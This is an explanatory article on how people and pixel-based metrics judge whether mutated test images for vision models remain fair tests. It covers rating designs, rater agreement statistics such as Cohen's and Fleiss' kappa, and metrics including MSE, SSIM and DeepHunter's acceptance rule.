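# Human Ratings and Numerical Metrics for Judging Mutated Test Images of Vision Models

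## Mutated test images and the properties they must keep

A vision model is a program, almost always a trained neural network, that takes an image and returns a decision, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, the outlines of the cars in a street, or a steering angle. Developers test the model on images whose correct answers they already know. They rarely have enough of these images, so they alter existing ones, for instance by brightening a photograph or adding snow to it, and check whether the model's answer stays correct. A wrong answer counts against the model only if the altered image is still a fair test, which the software that alters images does not guarantee. People can judge this by looking at the images, or a program can compute a numerical metric from the pixels, from the features that a trained network extracts, or from a whole collection of images at once. Wang, Yuan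 and colleagues (2024) applied both kinds of judgement to the same edited images in *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* and found that the two do not always agree.

### From a seed image to a reported failure

The standard way to measure a vision model is to count its correct answers on a labelled test set. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that a large, representative and correctly labelled test set is often unobtainable or extremely costly. The shortage matters most when a model is about to be used in a new place. SmartInside AI, a South Korean company whose models detect defects in power-grid equipment, had photographs of Korean utility poles and wanted to test its models for Canadian weather. According to Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based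 DL Systems*, the company turned 847 photographs into 7,623 test images by making nine versions of each, with rain, fog or snow at one of three strengths.

Testing with altered copies takes little labeling work because the original, the *seed image*, usually comes with a label. For a new photograph, somebody has to work out the right answer, which testers call the oracle problem (an *oracle* is the rule that determines the correct output for a test input). For an altered copy, the tester assumes that the right answer is the same as for the seed. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks a relation between two outputs, here equality, and needs no independent answer for the second.

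Wang and colleagues illustrate their mutations with a photograph of a dog on grass. The tester first gives this seed image to the *system under test*, the model whose failures the test should reveal, and keeps the image only if the model labels it "dog". If the model already got the seed wrong, a wrong label after the alteration would not show that the alteration had any effect. A *mutation* then replaces the grass with snow, which yields the *mutated image*. The oracle is still "dog", so if the model now labels the image "wolf", the testing tool compares the two labels and reports a failure. Nobody has looked at the mutated image yet, so the tool reports this failure even if the snow covers the dog.

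### How testers alter images

The simplest mutations apply a formula to x, the image's grid of pixel values. Adding a positive constant, x + c, brightens the image. Multiplying by a constant greater than 1, x × c, raises the contrast because it widens the gaps between light and dark pixels.

Rotations and shifts move pixels without changing their values. A pixel at (i, j) goes to (i′, j′) = A(i, j) + b. For a rotation by the angle θ, the matrix A has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), and b is zero. For a shift, A is the identity matrix and b holds the horizontal and vertical distances. Testers control these mutations through their parameters and can, for example, rule out shrinking an image below half its size. The right limit has to be determined empirically. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) sets it at the point where human performance drops significantly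 below performance on the original images. To find that point, the researchers showed participants each image for 200 milliseconds and sorted the image pairs by the amount of visible change.

No such formula can turn a summer street into a winter one, so testers use generative networks for style and weather transfer. These networks learn a look from one set of images and apply it to another, showing the dog in the manner of Van Gogh or a driving scene under snow. Their training encourages them to keep the content but does not guarantee it, and Wang and colleagues note that this constraint can fail between images of dissimilar objects.

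Another family of methods uses a generative model, which can represent an image as a compressed list of numbers, a latent vector, and turn that vector back into an image. Small moves in the *latent space*, the space of these vectors, can change pose or shape. In *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) edited images of standing Border Collies to show them lying down by moving in one direction. The moves can also be random. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) use a tool that changes the old vector z to z + ε·δ, where ε is random noise and δ is a step size. A genetic algorithm then computes a margin for each resulting image, which is the classifier's confidence in the expected label minus its confidence in the strongest rival. The algorithm keeps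 the vectors with the smallest margins, breeds new ones from them, and stops when a margin turns negative, which means the classifier has switched to another label.

The newest family of mutations edits images from written instructions. Wang and colleagues used instructions such as "Dress the dog with clothes", and *AutoMT* (2025), a framework for testing driving systems, passes prompts such as "make it rainy" to InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a whole scene this way. Written instructions give testers much more freedom in what to change, but testers can no longer limit the change by keeping an angle or constant within bounds.

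(Software engineers also use "mutation testing" for a different practice, in which they plant artificial faults in the network itself to see whether a test set exposes them.)

### Five properties that come apart

An ordinary program can reject bad input, as a square-root function does when it raises an error for a negative number. Riccio and Tonella observe that a classifier of animal pictures will instead return the name of an animal for a photograph of a car. They therefore define a *valid* input as one to which "a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". A mutated image can meet this definition without keeping the seed image's label or looking realistic.

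*Naturalness*, also called realism, is whether a picture is believable, in the sense that it could occur in the real world. Riccio and Tonella distinguish it from validity with the example of a digitally modified dog that looks extremely unrealistic but that people still recognise as an animal. Wang and colleagues asked image editors to make this kind of picture by giving a dog bionic legs.

*Label preservation* means that people still give the mutated image the seed's label. An image can be valid and natural without preserving its label. Riccio and Tonella ran Sinvad, a tool that perturbs latent vectors, on seed photographs of house numbers, all labelled 5. Among the images on which two crowd workers agreed, the workers judged 90% valid, but only 9% of the valid images were still a 5, and people saw one of the others as a 1.

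Two more properties concern the edit itself. Wang and colleagues call them *alignment*, which means that the mutation made the intended change, and *faithfulness*, which means that it preserved whatever should have stayed the same. If an edit changes nothing, the image stays as natural as before, keeps its label, and is perfectly faithful, but it has no alignment. As a sanity check, Wang and colleagues included ten unaltered seed images in each rater's questions, expecting scores of 0 for alignment and 5 for faithfulness on their scale from 0 to 5.

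They expected a 5 for validity too, but they use that word differently from Riccio and Tonella. Their third criterion covers the image as a whole. Their example of an image that fails it is a portrait in which GPT-4V, a multimodal model from OpenAI, closed the eyes as instructed but left a sharp edge around them. By the definitions above, the portrait is valid because it is still recognizable as a face, but it is unnatural.

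Ghobari and colleagues use yet another criterion, whether the edited picture is a legitimate modification of the original. One of their snowy power-grid pictures fails because even experts can't see the equipment through the white-out, and another because the snowflakes make no sense in the scene. An image could also pass the hired labellers and still fail if, for instance, the edit had made a cracked insulator whole, which only the company's experts could be relied on to notice. On a second data set, the same researchers test for label preservation, counting an image as valid when people give it the same label as the original. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that input validity in this field has multiple dimensions. Comparing percentages of "valid" images across studies therefore means little unless one knows what the raters in each study had to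 decide.

These distinctions still matter with better image editors. *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had people rate five leading editors on 1,315 image-instruction pairs, with separate scores for following the instruction, leaving the rest of the image alone and visual quality. An edit counted as a success only if its average rating reached a set threshold on all three. No editor succeeded more than 22% of the time, and all did markedly better at following the instruction than on the other two scores. The instructions were deliberately hard, so the success rate for a simple one like "make it rainy" may well be higher. Testers should still worry about the gap between the scores, because an image that shows the requested change looks like a success at first glance.

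### What a defect does to the test result

If a mutated image is no longer valid or no longer matches its original label, the oracle is wrong, which usually causes a *false failure*. For example, if a mutation turns a house number from a 5 into a 1 and the classifier outputs "1", the tool reports a misclassification. A model that still outputs "5" for that image passes the test even though it is wrong.

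Poor alignment tends to hide failures. If a rotation leaves the image unchanged, the model gives the same answer as before, and the tester concludes that it handles rotation. This is a *missed failure*, and it cannot be detected from the log.

The harm from poor faithfulness is harder to predict. An editor that should only close a person's eyes may also change the hair and the nose. This unplanned change can make the oracle wrong, because the photograph now shows somebody else, and the reported failure is then false. The failure may also be real but caused by the changed hair. If the developer blames the closed eyes, this *wrong diagnosis* misdirects the repair.

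A lack of naturalness harms the test's verdict least, because a model that misreads a clearly recognisable dog has made a mistake even if the image looks odd. Whether the mistake matters depends on the purpose of the test. Riccio and Tonella consider tiny, targeted pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because working cameras seldom produce them.

These defects are common enough to change the totals. Maryam and colleagues showed two crowd workers each image that had made a classifier switch labels. The table gives their counts at the larger of two step sizes for the diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The last column is calculated from the others.

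| Task | Reported misclassifications | Valid | Valid, with the seed's label | Share of reports that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

The shares err on the low side, since an image on which the two workers disagreed counts as a report but not as valid. The diffusion model also made its own seeds from a text prompt, so some labels may have been doubtful from the start. Doubtful seed labels cannot fully explain the low shares, though, because a simpler generator in the same study, a variational autoencoder, started from real test images, and only 36 of its 99 reports were valid for handwritten digits and 4 of 39 for CIFAR-10.

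Some newer tools distinguish possible failures from confirmed ones. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models that take an image and a text, where an edit to the image can make a true statement about it false. It calls a changed output a "candidate", which becomes a "confirmed failure" once an automated judge has established that the input is valid, that the seed's answer still holds and that the model's output is wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the candidates, after filters had removed the variants most likely to change the answer.

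### The two errors of a check

Any such check, by a person or a program, can wrongly accept an unfair image or reject a fair one. Ghobari and colleagues describe the consequences of both errors. Accepted unfair images use up the testing budget and lead engineers to investigate failures that would never occur in operation. They can also create false confidence, because fair images tested in that time might have exposed a real flaw. Rejecting fair images discards good tests, along with any failures they would have revealed.

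Papers use the term "false positive" for different errors. Ghobari and colleagues use it for an unfair image that the check accepted, while Wang and colleagues use it for a failure that the test reported when the model had made no error. The first can lead to the second, but not always, because the model may happen to give the expected answer on the unfair image.

When a check compares a single score with a threshold, a stricter threshold accepts fewer invalid images but rejects more valid ones. If the score is badly chosen, the same threshold can accept an invalid image and reject a valid one. Yuan and colleagues show a handwritten 1 with most of its stroke erased, next to a copy of the same digit that they rotated and rescaled. The erased digit is unreadable, yet it differs from the original in fewer pixels than the rotated one, which is still a 1. A limit on the number of changed pixels,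 set between the two, would accept the erased digit and reject the rotated one.

Combining several scores does not remove the problem. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) screened generated digits by the classifier's confidence and two similarity measures before human reviewers saw them. The reviewers accepted 11 of 25 digits made with the generator's ordinary setting. Other settings pull latent vectors towards their average, which makes the images more typical and less varied. With the best of these settings, reviewers accepted 20 of 25.

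## How people rate mutated images

People can judge all five properties of a mutated image, but each property needs its own question. One person may call a smeared house number a 5, while another calls the same image an implausible photograph. They don't disagree, because the first person judged the label and the second judged the naturalness.

### What each question measures

In the simplest design, raters name what they see. For digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Maryam and colleagues gave raters ten classes and an eleventh option for images outside the domain, such as "Not a handwritten digit". An image counts as valid if the rater picks any of the ten classes, and it has also kept its label if that class matches the seed's. The rater can answer without seeing the seed or knowing which class the tester expects.

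ImageNet has a thousand classes, too many to list, so Riccio and Tonella let workers choose between the seed's class, the class that the classifier had wrongly predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects". Maryam and colleagues replaced the single wrong prediction with the classifier's eight most common ones, which gives an unsure worker less reason to settle on the seed's class. Both versions are lenient about validity because only "No real-world objects" marks an image as invalid, so a picture of something outside the thousand classes still counts as valid.

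Neither version lets workers mark that they are unsure, so a worker who guesses "5" ticks the same box as one who is certain. Yet Riccio and Tonella define a valid image as one that a person can label confidently.

In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) asked raters whether an image showed a named class, such as a stingray, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as the possible answers. This measures label preservation directly and lets raters express doubt, but naming the class may lead them to accept a stingray they would never have thought of themselves. A "no" is also hard to interpret, because the image may show a different animal, in which case it is valid with a new label, or it may show nothing recognisable.

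Alignment and faithfulness describe the change from the seed image to the mutated one, so raters have to see both. Wang and colleagues, for example, had doctoral students score their edited images from 0 to 5. But seeing the seed makes people worse at judging whether the label is preserved, because someone who has just looked at a clear image of the digit 5 is more likely to see a 5 in the distorted image next to it.

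Raters also use graded scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Comparing two images avoids this problem. In the rating study for *TRIG* (2026), which concerns the realism of textures in generated images, participants saw two images of the same ImageNet class from different sources. They chose the one with the more realistic surface, such as fur, skin or foliage, or called it a tie. They were asked to judge texture, not sharpness. Otherwise, a crisp artificial image might well beat a slightly blurred photograph. Comparisons can rank generators but set no minimum standard, since the winner of a pair may still be useless as a test.

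A time limit also changes what the ratings measure. Participants in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* had 200 milliseconds per image and a forced choice such as "car" or "not car", so they could report only what they recognised at a glance, which is less than an unhurried labeller can work out.

Specialists can answer questions that lay raters can't, but researchers often use them only to tell real images from synthetic ones. In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025), members of the research team tried to pick out the real radiograph in groups of four, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and also rated realism. If experts do no better than guessing, the synthetic images look natural, but a doctor might not reach the right diagnosis from them. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025),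 four embryologists judged whether each picture of an early embryo was real and also scored the embryo's quality. They agreed little on which pictures were real and more on quality. The quality scores matter more for testing a model that grades embryos, because the grade is the label.

### Recruiting and checking raters

Maryam and colleagues hired their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% for earlier work. Each survey also contained an attention check, an image with an obvious answer, and the researchers used only the answers of people who got it right. One such check is not very strict, because a person who clicks at random passes an eleven-option check one time in eleven, and a check with "yes", "no" and "unsure" one time in three. Researchers can still lose many responses, as in one of Weissl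 and colleagues' experiments, which included a check in every batch and where only 71.6% of the responses were valid.

An attention check won't catch a careful rater who has misunderstood the question. Participants in the *TRIG* study therefore practised first, on the same screen they would use later. After each decision they saw the intended answer and a short explanation, and some of the examples were ties. This practice should make raters more consistent, though partly because it teaches them the researchers' view of borderline cases.

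Raters may also pick up hints about the expected answer. The *TRIG* study hid the source of each image and assigned the left and right positions at random. Hints are harder to avoid when people work alongside software. *Fooling the Crowd with Deep Learning-based Methods* (Marzahl, Aubreville and colleagues, 2019) studied crowd workers grading microscope slides of cells together with an algorithm, and found the combination promising, provided that a careful setup removes potential biases. A tester who shows raters the classifier's output next to a mutated image risks the same kind of bias.

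Researchers then have to decide how to handle disagreements, and the choice can change the result a lot. In a hypothetical set of 100 images with two raters each, both raters call 60 images valid and 20 invalid, and they disagree on the other 20.

- Riccio and Tonella drop the splits. By their rule, 60 of 80 images are valid, or 75%.
- Maryam and colleagues also describe the splits as excluded, but their percentages divide by all the images. By their rule the share is 60%.
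- Averaging all 200 answers, as Weissl and colleagues do with theirs, gives 70%.

Requiring all raters to agree is even stricter when there are more of them. *RSRCC* (2026), a set of questions and answers about pairs of satellite or aerial images, used three evaluators per item and counted an answer as correct only if all three agreed with it. If each evaluator independently accepts a correct answer 90% of the time, all three accept it only 73% of the time.

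### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who never look at the images will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) gives the standard formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of images on which the two raters gave the same answer. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

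The correction matters most when nearly all images get the same answer, as often happens with validity. In this invented example, two raters judge 100 mutated images.

| | Rater B: valid | Rater B: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: valid | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Rater A: invalid | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Two raters agree on 92 of 100 images, so the observed agreement Pₒ is 0.92. Each rater says "valid" 95% of the time, so by chance both would say "valid" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the images and "invalid" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The chance agreement Pₑ is therefore 0.905, and κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. If the raters had agreed on 46 valid and 46 invalid images, with the same eight disagreements, Pₑ would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.84.

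The two raters agreed 92% of the time, but of the nine images that at least one of them objected to, they both objected to only one. A tester who wants to find invalid images therefore can't rely on this pair.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, and the raters need not be the same people for every image. The formula for κ stays the same, but Pₒ now comes from pairs of raters. If n people rate an image and nⱼ of them choose answer j, the share of agreeing pairs for this image is

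Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If eight of ten raters answer "yes" and two answer "no", the share of rater pairs that agree is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / 90, or 64%. Pₒ is the average of this share over all images. Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all answers given.

One-sided answers are a problem in real studies. Riccio and Tonella's workers agreed on 96 of the 100 handwritten digits made by Sinvad, the tool that perturbs latent vectors, and judged all 96 valid. Fleiss' kappa for these answers, calculated from the published counts, is −0.02. This low value probably doesn't mean the workers were careless, since they had almost no invalid images on which to show that they could recognise one.

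A low kappa can mean that a generator produces realistic images. In the melanoma study, two dermatologists sorted real skin images from synthetic ones and reached a kappa of only 0.173. If synthetic images are realistic enough, experts have to guess, and their answers then agree less. *SynthForensics* (2026), a study of synthetic videos of people, interprets its data the same way. Its participants agreed on a clear preference when they compared its videos with those of older collections, but mostly chose the option for indecision when they compared them with real footage. Such a result is good for a tester who asks about naturalness but bad for one who asks about the label, because the oracle needs one right answer.

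Training annotators doesn't guarantee that they will agree, either. *SynthForensics* cites an earlier study of video quality in which trained annotators scored between 0.107 and 0.339 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. Crowd workers in that study scored between 0.177 and 0.451.

### The benchmark of generative test generators

Maryam and colleagues studied which kind of generative model produces the most useful failures. They compared variational autoencoders, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The study had 364 raters, but there were so many images that only two people answered each of the 182 surveys. The failures in the published table add up to 1,819 images, or about ten per survey.

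For CIFAR-10, the researchers began with 100 seeds per generator and kept those the classifier labelled correctly, which left 69 for the GAN and 87 for the diffusion model. The table covers these seeds for both initial step sizes in latent space.

| Generator | Initial step | Reported failures | Valid | Valid, with the seed's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | small | 46 | 21 | 4 |
| GAN | large | 69 | 22 | 5 |
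| Diffusion model | small | 78 | 47 | 29 |
| Diffusion model | large | 87 | 54 | 37 |

At the large step, both generators turned every usable seed into a failure. Counted this way the diffusion model leads by 87 to 69, about a quarter more. The ratings change the comparison. People accepted 22 of the GAN's 69 images as valid (32%), and only 5 of those 22 still had the seed's label (23%). For the diffusion model, 54 of 87 images were valid (62%), and 37 of the 54 had kept their label (69%). The lead is now 37 to 5, or more than seven to one. (The authors write of up to 32 times more preserved labels, but 32 is the difference between the two counts.)

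In the GAN's rows, the larger step produced 23 more failures than the smaller one, but only one more failure that was a valid image with the right label. A tester who counts only failures can miss this. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence, across all their tasks, that larger steps harm validity or label preservation, but for this generator the larger step mostly added work for the raters.

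The validity counts may be too high. The researchers describe two workers as agreeing that an image is valid if both chose a class from the domain. Taken literally, this makes an image valid if one worker calls it a cat and the other a dog, although it is doubtful that anyone could label it confidently. The researchers also do not say how many of the failed images the workers disagreed on, so the 33 diffusion model images that failed the first stage could be mostly unrecognisable or mostly images that one of the two workers recognised.

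### The HyperNet-Adaptation ratings

Weissl and colleagues collected many more opinions per image but used far fewer images. Their method, HyNeA, generates an image from random noise with a diffusion model, then trains a small additional network that alters the image until the system under test gives a chosen wrong answer. They compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which blends latent vectors in a GAN, and with GIFTbench, their name for the diffusion-based generator from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark.

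The raters saw images from ten ImageNet classes, including pizza, teddy bear, hen and several sharks and rays. The researchers made two batches, each with 22 images and an attention check, and randomly assigned each rater to one. They paid about two dollars per completed survey. Each batch had ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, which covered only pizzas and teddy bears. The batches received 11 and 9 valid responses. Raters scored each image's realism from 1 to 5 and answered the question about its class.

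| Method | Images | "Yes" | "Unsure" | "No" | Label preservation | Realism (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 155 | 5 | 40 | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| Mimicry | 20 | 50 | 15 | 135 | 0.287 | 0.388 |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 17 | 3 | 20 | 0.463 | 0.438 |

The two columns on the right show the published scores, while the counts of answers are reconstructed. The paper defines label preservation as the fraction of test images that people judge to have kept their class, but its figures fit a calculation that counts each "unsure" as half a "yes". Twenty raters each judged ten HyNeA images, giving 200 answers, of which five (2.5%) were "unsure". With 155 "yes" answers, this calculation gives exactly the published mean and standard deviation. It also reproduces the figures for the other two methods. If only "yes" answers count, the scores fall slightly, to 78%, 25% and 43%, and HyNeA stays well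 ahead.

HyNeA's lead over both rivals was statistically significant for label preservation and realism (p < 0.01). On the original five-point scale, its average realism was 4, against about 2.6 for Mimicry. The GIFTbench result is much less certain because it depends on only four images. In Maryam and colleagues' own benchmark, at the larger step, 109 of the diffusion model's 160 failures on pizzas and teddy bears (68%) were valid and had kept their label, compared with 46% here. The gap may arise because the two studies tested different classifiers and asked different questions, but a sample of four could also produce it by chance.

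Fleiss' kappa for the study was 0.336, which the authors call fair agreement. They do not report a separate value for each of the two questions. If this value describes the question about the class, two randomly chosen raters agreed about 64% of the time, compared with 45% expected by chance (calculated from the reconstructed counts). Even though the question named the class, people often disagreed about whether it was in the image.

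### How far human labels are ground truth

In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) use such human labels as the ground truth for scoring automated validators. They reused Riccio and Tonella's labels and hired 96 new workers to label additional ImageNet images, again with two workers per image. They discarded the images on which the two disagreed.

By Riccio and Tonella's definition, validity depends on what people can recognise, so asking people measures it directly. Dropping the images on which the two workers disagree also makes the remaining labels more reliable. If each worker judges a clear image correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other, both will be right on 81% of the images and both wrong on 1%, so almost 99% of the remaining labels will be correct.

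The calculation fails for unclear images. If half of all people would call an image valid, two workers will agree half the time. When they do, the image is recorded with a definite label, although another pair of workers could just as easily have given it the opposite one. Five workers would all agree only 6% of the time, so adding workers exposes most of these cases.

Dropping the images that raters disagree on also changes which images the study covers. Riccio and Tonella's workers agreed on only 68% to 76% of the house numbers, depending on the generator, and on 10 of Sinvad's 20 ImageNet images. They judged six of those ten valid, which gives the published figure of 60%, but the true share among all 20 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. People found the discarded images hard to judge, and an automated validator may well make more mistakes on them too. Its accuracy measured without them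 is then likely to be higher than its accuracy in use, where it has to judge every image.

Some images are hard to read even before they are mutated. The house numbers and the CIFAR-10 photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Riccio and Tonella suspect that low resolution is why people accepted fewer house numbers than handwritten digits. To separate the effect of the mutation from that of the original image, raters can also label the unaltered seeds, as participants did in the 200-millisecond experiment. If people fail on 10% of the seeds and 25% of the mutated images, the mutation accounts for roughly 15 percentage points of the failure rate.

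Lay raters can also agree with each other and be wrong. Weissl and colleagues' classes include both the stingray and the electric ray, which many people could not tell apart. Lay raters can decide whether they recognise an animal in the picture, but it takes a zoologist to judge whether that animal is an electric ray.

Expert review, the obvious remedy, also has limits. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) warns that agreement even among experts can be only fair to moderate, and that effects such as anchoring, the pull of a first impression or suggested answer, can influence their labels. This warning is partly a justification for the study's use of no human raters. The embryologists' answers support the warning for judgements of realism, but also suggest that experts are more consistent on questions their profession has trained them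 to answer.

Another remedy is to keep "unsure" as a result, which is more useful than discarding it. Weissl and colleagues treat a high share of such answers as a sign that an image may lie outside the valid domain. Counting "unsure" as half a "yes" loses this information. An image that all ten raters mark "unsure" because they can't read it scores 0.5, and so does an image that five raters confidently accept and five reject. The first image should probably be removed from the test set, but the second may be worth showing to an expert, who might find that half of the raters were mistaken.

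Adding raters is fairly inexpensive, at least for lay judgements. At Weissl and colleagues' rate of about two dollars for 23 questions, one answer costs roughly nine cents. Two opinions on each of the 1,819 images in Maryam and colleagues' benchmark would therefore cost about $320, and ten opinions about $1,600, before platform fees. Testers can save money by adding raters only where the first two disagree, but they would miss unclear images on which the first two happened to agree.

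## Metrics that compare pixels with the original

Human ratings cost only cents each, but collecting them takes too long when a tool makes thousands of images in one run. A program can compare a mutated image with its seed in a fraction of a second. The simplest way to do this is with pixel-level metrics, which use only the pixel values of the two images. These metrics differ in which changes count as large, and none of them accounts for what the image shows.

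### Differences between pixels

Let x₁ to xₙ be the pixel values of a greyscale seed image, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and y₁ to yₙ the values of the mutated image. The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the average squared difference:

MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)²

Because of the squaring, one pixel that changes by 100 counts as much as a hundred pixels that change by 10. The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels, with higher values for more similar images:

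PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR depends on the images only through the MSE, so it ranks them in the same order and makes the same mistakes.

The Lₚ distances are a family of measures of the pixel differences between two images. L₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, and L₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For images of the same size, L₂ gives the same ranking as the MSE. L₀ is the number of pixels that changed, however slightly, and L∞ is the largest change in any single pixel.

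A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose a tester adds 50 to every pixel and no value leaves the range. Every squared difference is 2,500, so the MSE is also 2,500. The black background turns dark grey, but the digit is still readable. Another mutation changes only 49 pixels, each by 200, and has the same MSE: 49 × 200² / 784 = 2,500. But 49 pixels are enough for two strokes about three pixels wide and eight long, which can close the gaps on the left of a 3 and make it an 8.

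Small movements score even worse. For example, a 1 might be drawn as a vertical bar 3 pixels wide and 20 high, with the value 200 on black. Moving the image two pixels to the right darkens 40 pixels and lights up 40 others. The table compares the three mutations using calculated values.

| | Add 50 to every pixel | Change 49 pixels by 200 | Shift the 1 by two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,082 |
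| PSNR | 14.2 dB | 14.2 dB | 12.0 dB |
| L₀ | 784 | 49 | 80 |
| L₁ | 39,200 | 9,800 | 16,000 |
| L∞ | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Can people still read the original digit? | Yes | Possibly not | Yes |

The harmless shift of the 1 has the worst MSE of the three. L₀ and L₁ rank the brightened digit last and the redrawn 3, which may have become an 8, first. Only L∞ ranks the brightened digit first, and it gives the shifted 1 and the redrawn 3 the same score.

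Rotation causes the same problem, but not equally across the image. Turning the bar by 15 degrees about its centre moves its tips by 2.6 pixels, almost the bar's full width, but hardly moves its middle. The error also doesn't keep growing with the angle. After half a turn, the bar lies exactly on top of itself and the MSE is back to zero, although the same rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

*HDTest* (2021) describes a tool for testing classifiers built on hyperdimensional computing, a brain-inspired alternative to neural networks. Shifting an image by only 4.25 pixels on average changed the classifier's answer, yet the measured distances from the original images were much larger for shifts than for the tool's other mutations. The researchers therefore considered the distances meaningless for shifts.

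### DeepHunter's rule

A tester can combine two of these distances so that each makes up for a weakness of the other. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DeepHunter*, did this for a fuzz-testing tool, which mutates seeds over and over and looks for images that make the network behave in new ways. The tool has to decide automatically whether each mutated image still has the seed's meaning. Its rule has two parameters between 0 and 1, α for the share of pixels and β for the size of the change:

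- If L₀ is below α × n, the tool accepts the image, however large the changes are.
- Otherwise, it accepts the image only if L∞ is at most β × 255.

An image may therefore change a lot in a few places or a little everywhere. Yuan and colleagues give default values of α = 0.02 and β = 0.2. With these values, up to 15 pixels of a 28 by 28 digit can change by any amount, or any number of pixels can change by up to 51. The rule correctly accepts the brightened digit and rejects the one with 49 altered pixels, although the two images have equal MSE.

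It would also reject the shifted 1, which changes 80 pixels by 200. DeepHunter therefore doesn't apply these limits to affine transformations (shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing). It allows each image only one such transformation, which stops a series of small movements from adding up to a large one. Xie and colleagues report that, in their best result, 98% of the mutated images were valid and kept the seed's meaning.

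The rule lets more pixels change by a large amount as images grow. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 2% is 1,003 pixels, enough for a square of 31 by 31, so a mutation could paint over a distant pedestrian and still be accepted. The limit of 51 on smaller changes also allows a faint pencil stroke to disappear completely if it differs from the paper by only 40. Yet the rule rejects a digit that is brighter by 60 everywhere, which people can read easily. Yuan and colleagues conclude that pixel-based criteria can hardly ensure validity, and add that the results are sensitive to the chosen thresholds.

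They are equally critical of DeepTest, a testing tool for driving models, which limits the parameters of each transformation and discards images with an MSE of 1,000 or more. Many of the images that passed these checks were barely identifiable to people. Brightening every pixel of the MNIST digit by more than 31 would exceed that MSE limit, but changing 19 pixels by 200 would not.

Later tools have kept DeepHunter's rule. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses it with changes of contrast, blur and brightness, and mostly avoids affine transformations because they may make images unrecognisable. Avoiding them suits the rule, which would reject many small shifts that people hardly notice, but it also leaves a common real-world change, an object slightly off centre, largely untested.

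### Structure and visual information

Two other metrics compare patterns of neighbouring pixels. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) moves a small window across both images and computes, at each position, the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σ₁₂ between the seed (1) and the mutated image (2):

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

The constants C₁ and C₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for this range of pixel values, prevent division by numbers close to zero. The terms with μ compare brightness, and those with σ compare the pattern of light and dark. The final score is the average over all windows and is 1 for identical images.

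Adding 50 to every pixel leaves the pattern unchanged, so only the brightness terms change. In a grey patch with a mean of 100, SSIM falls to 0.92, which matches the impression that little has changed. In a completely black patch it falls to 0.003, because the formula depends on the ratio of the two means, and any increase from zero is enormous as a ratio. MNIST digits have mostly black backgrounds, so a harmless brightening can lower their SSIM sharply but barely change that of a daylight photograph.

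SSIM doesn't solve the problem of movement. In a 7-by-7-pixel window that contains the bar of the digit 1 both before and after its two-pixel shift, the score is −0.16, which is lower than the score of about 0 that two unrelated patterns would get.

*Visual information fidelity* (VIF) estimates how much of the information that a viewer could extract from the seed is still available in the mutated image. It separates each image into layers of coarse and fine detail. Within each layer, it describes the mutated image locally as the seed's detail multiplied by a factor g, plus random noise with variance σᵥ². In simplified form, with the sums running over all places and layers,

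VIF = Σ log(1 + g²s² / (σᵥ² + σₙ²)) / Σ log(1 + s² / σₙ²)

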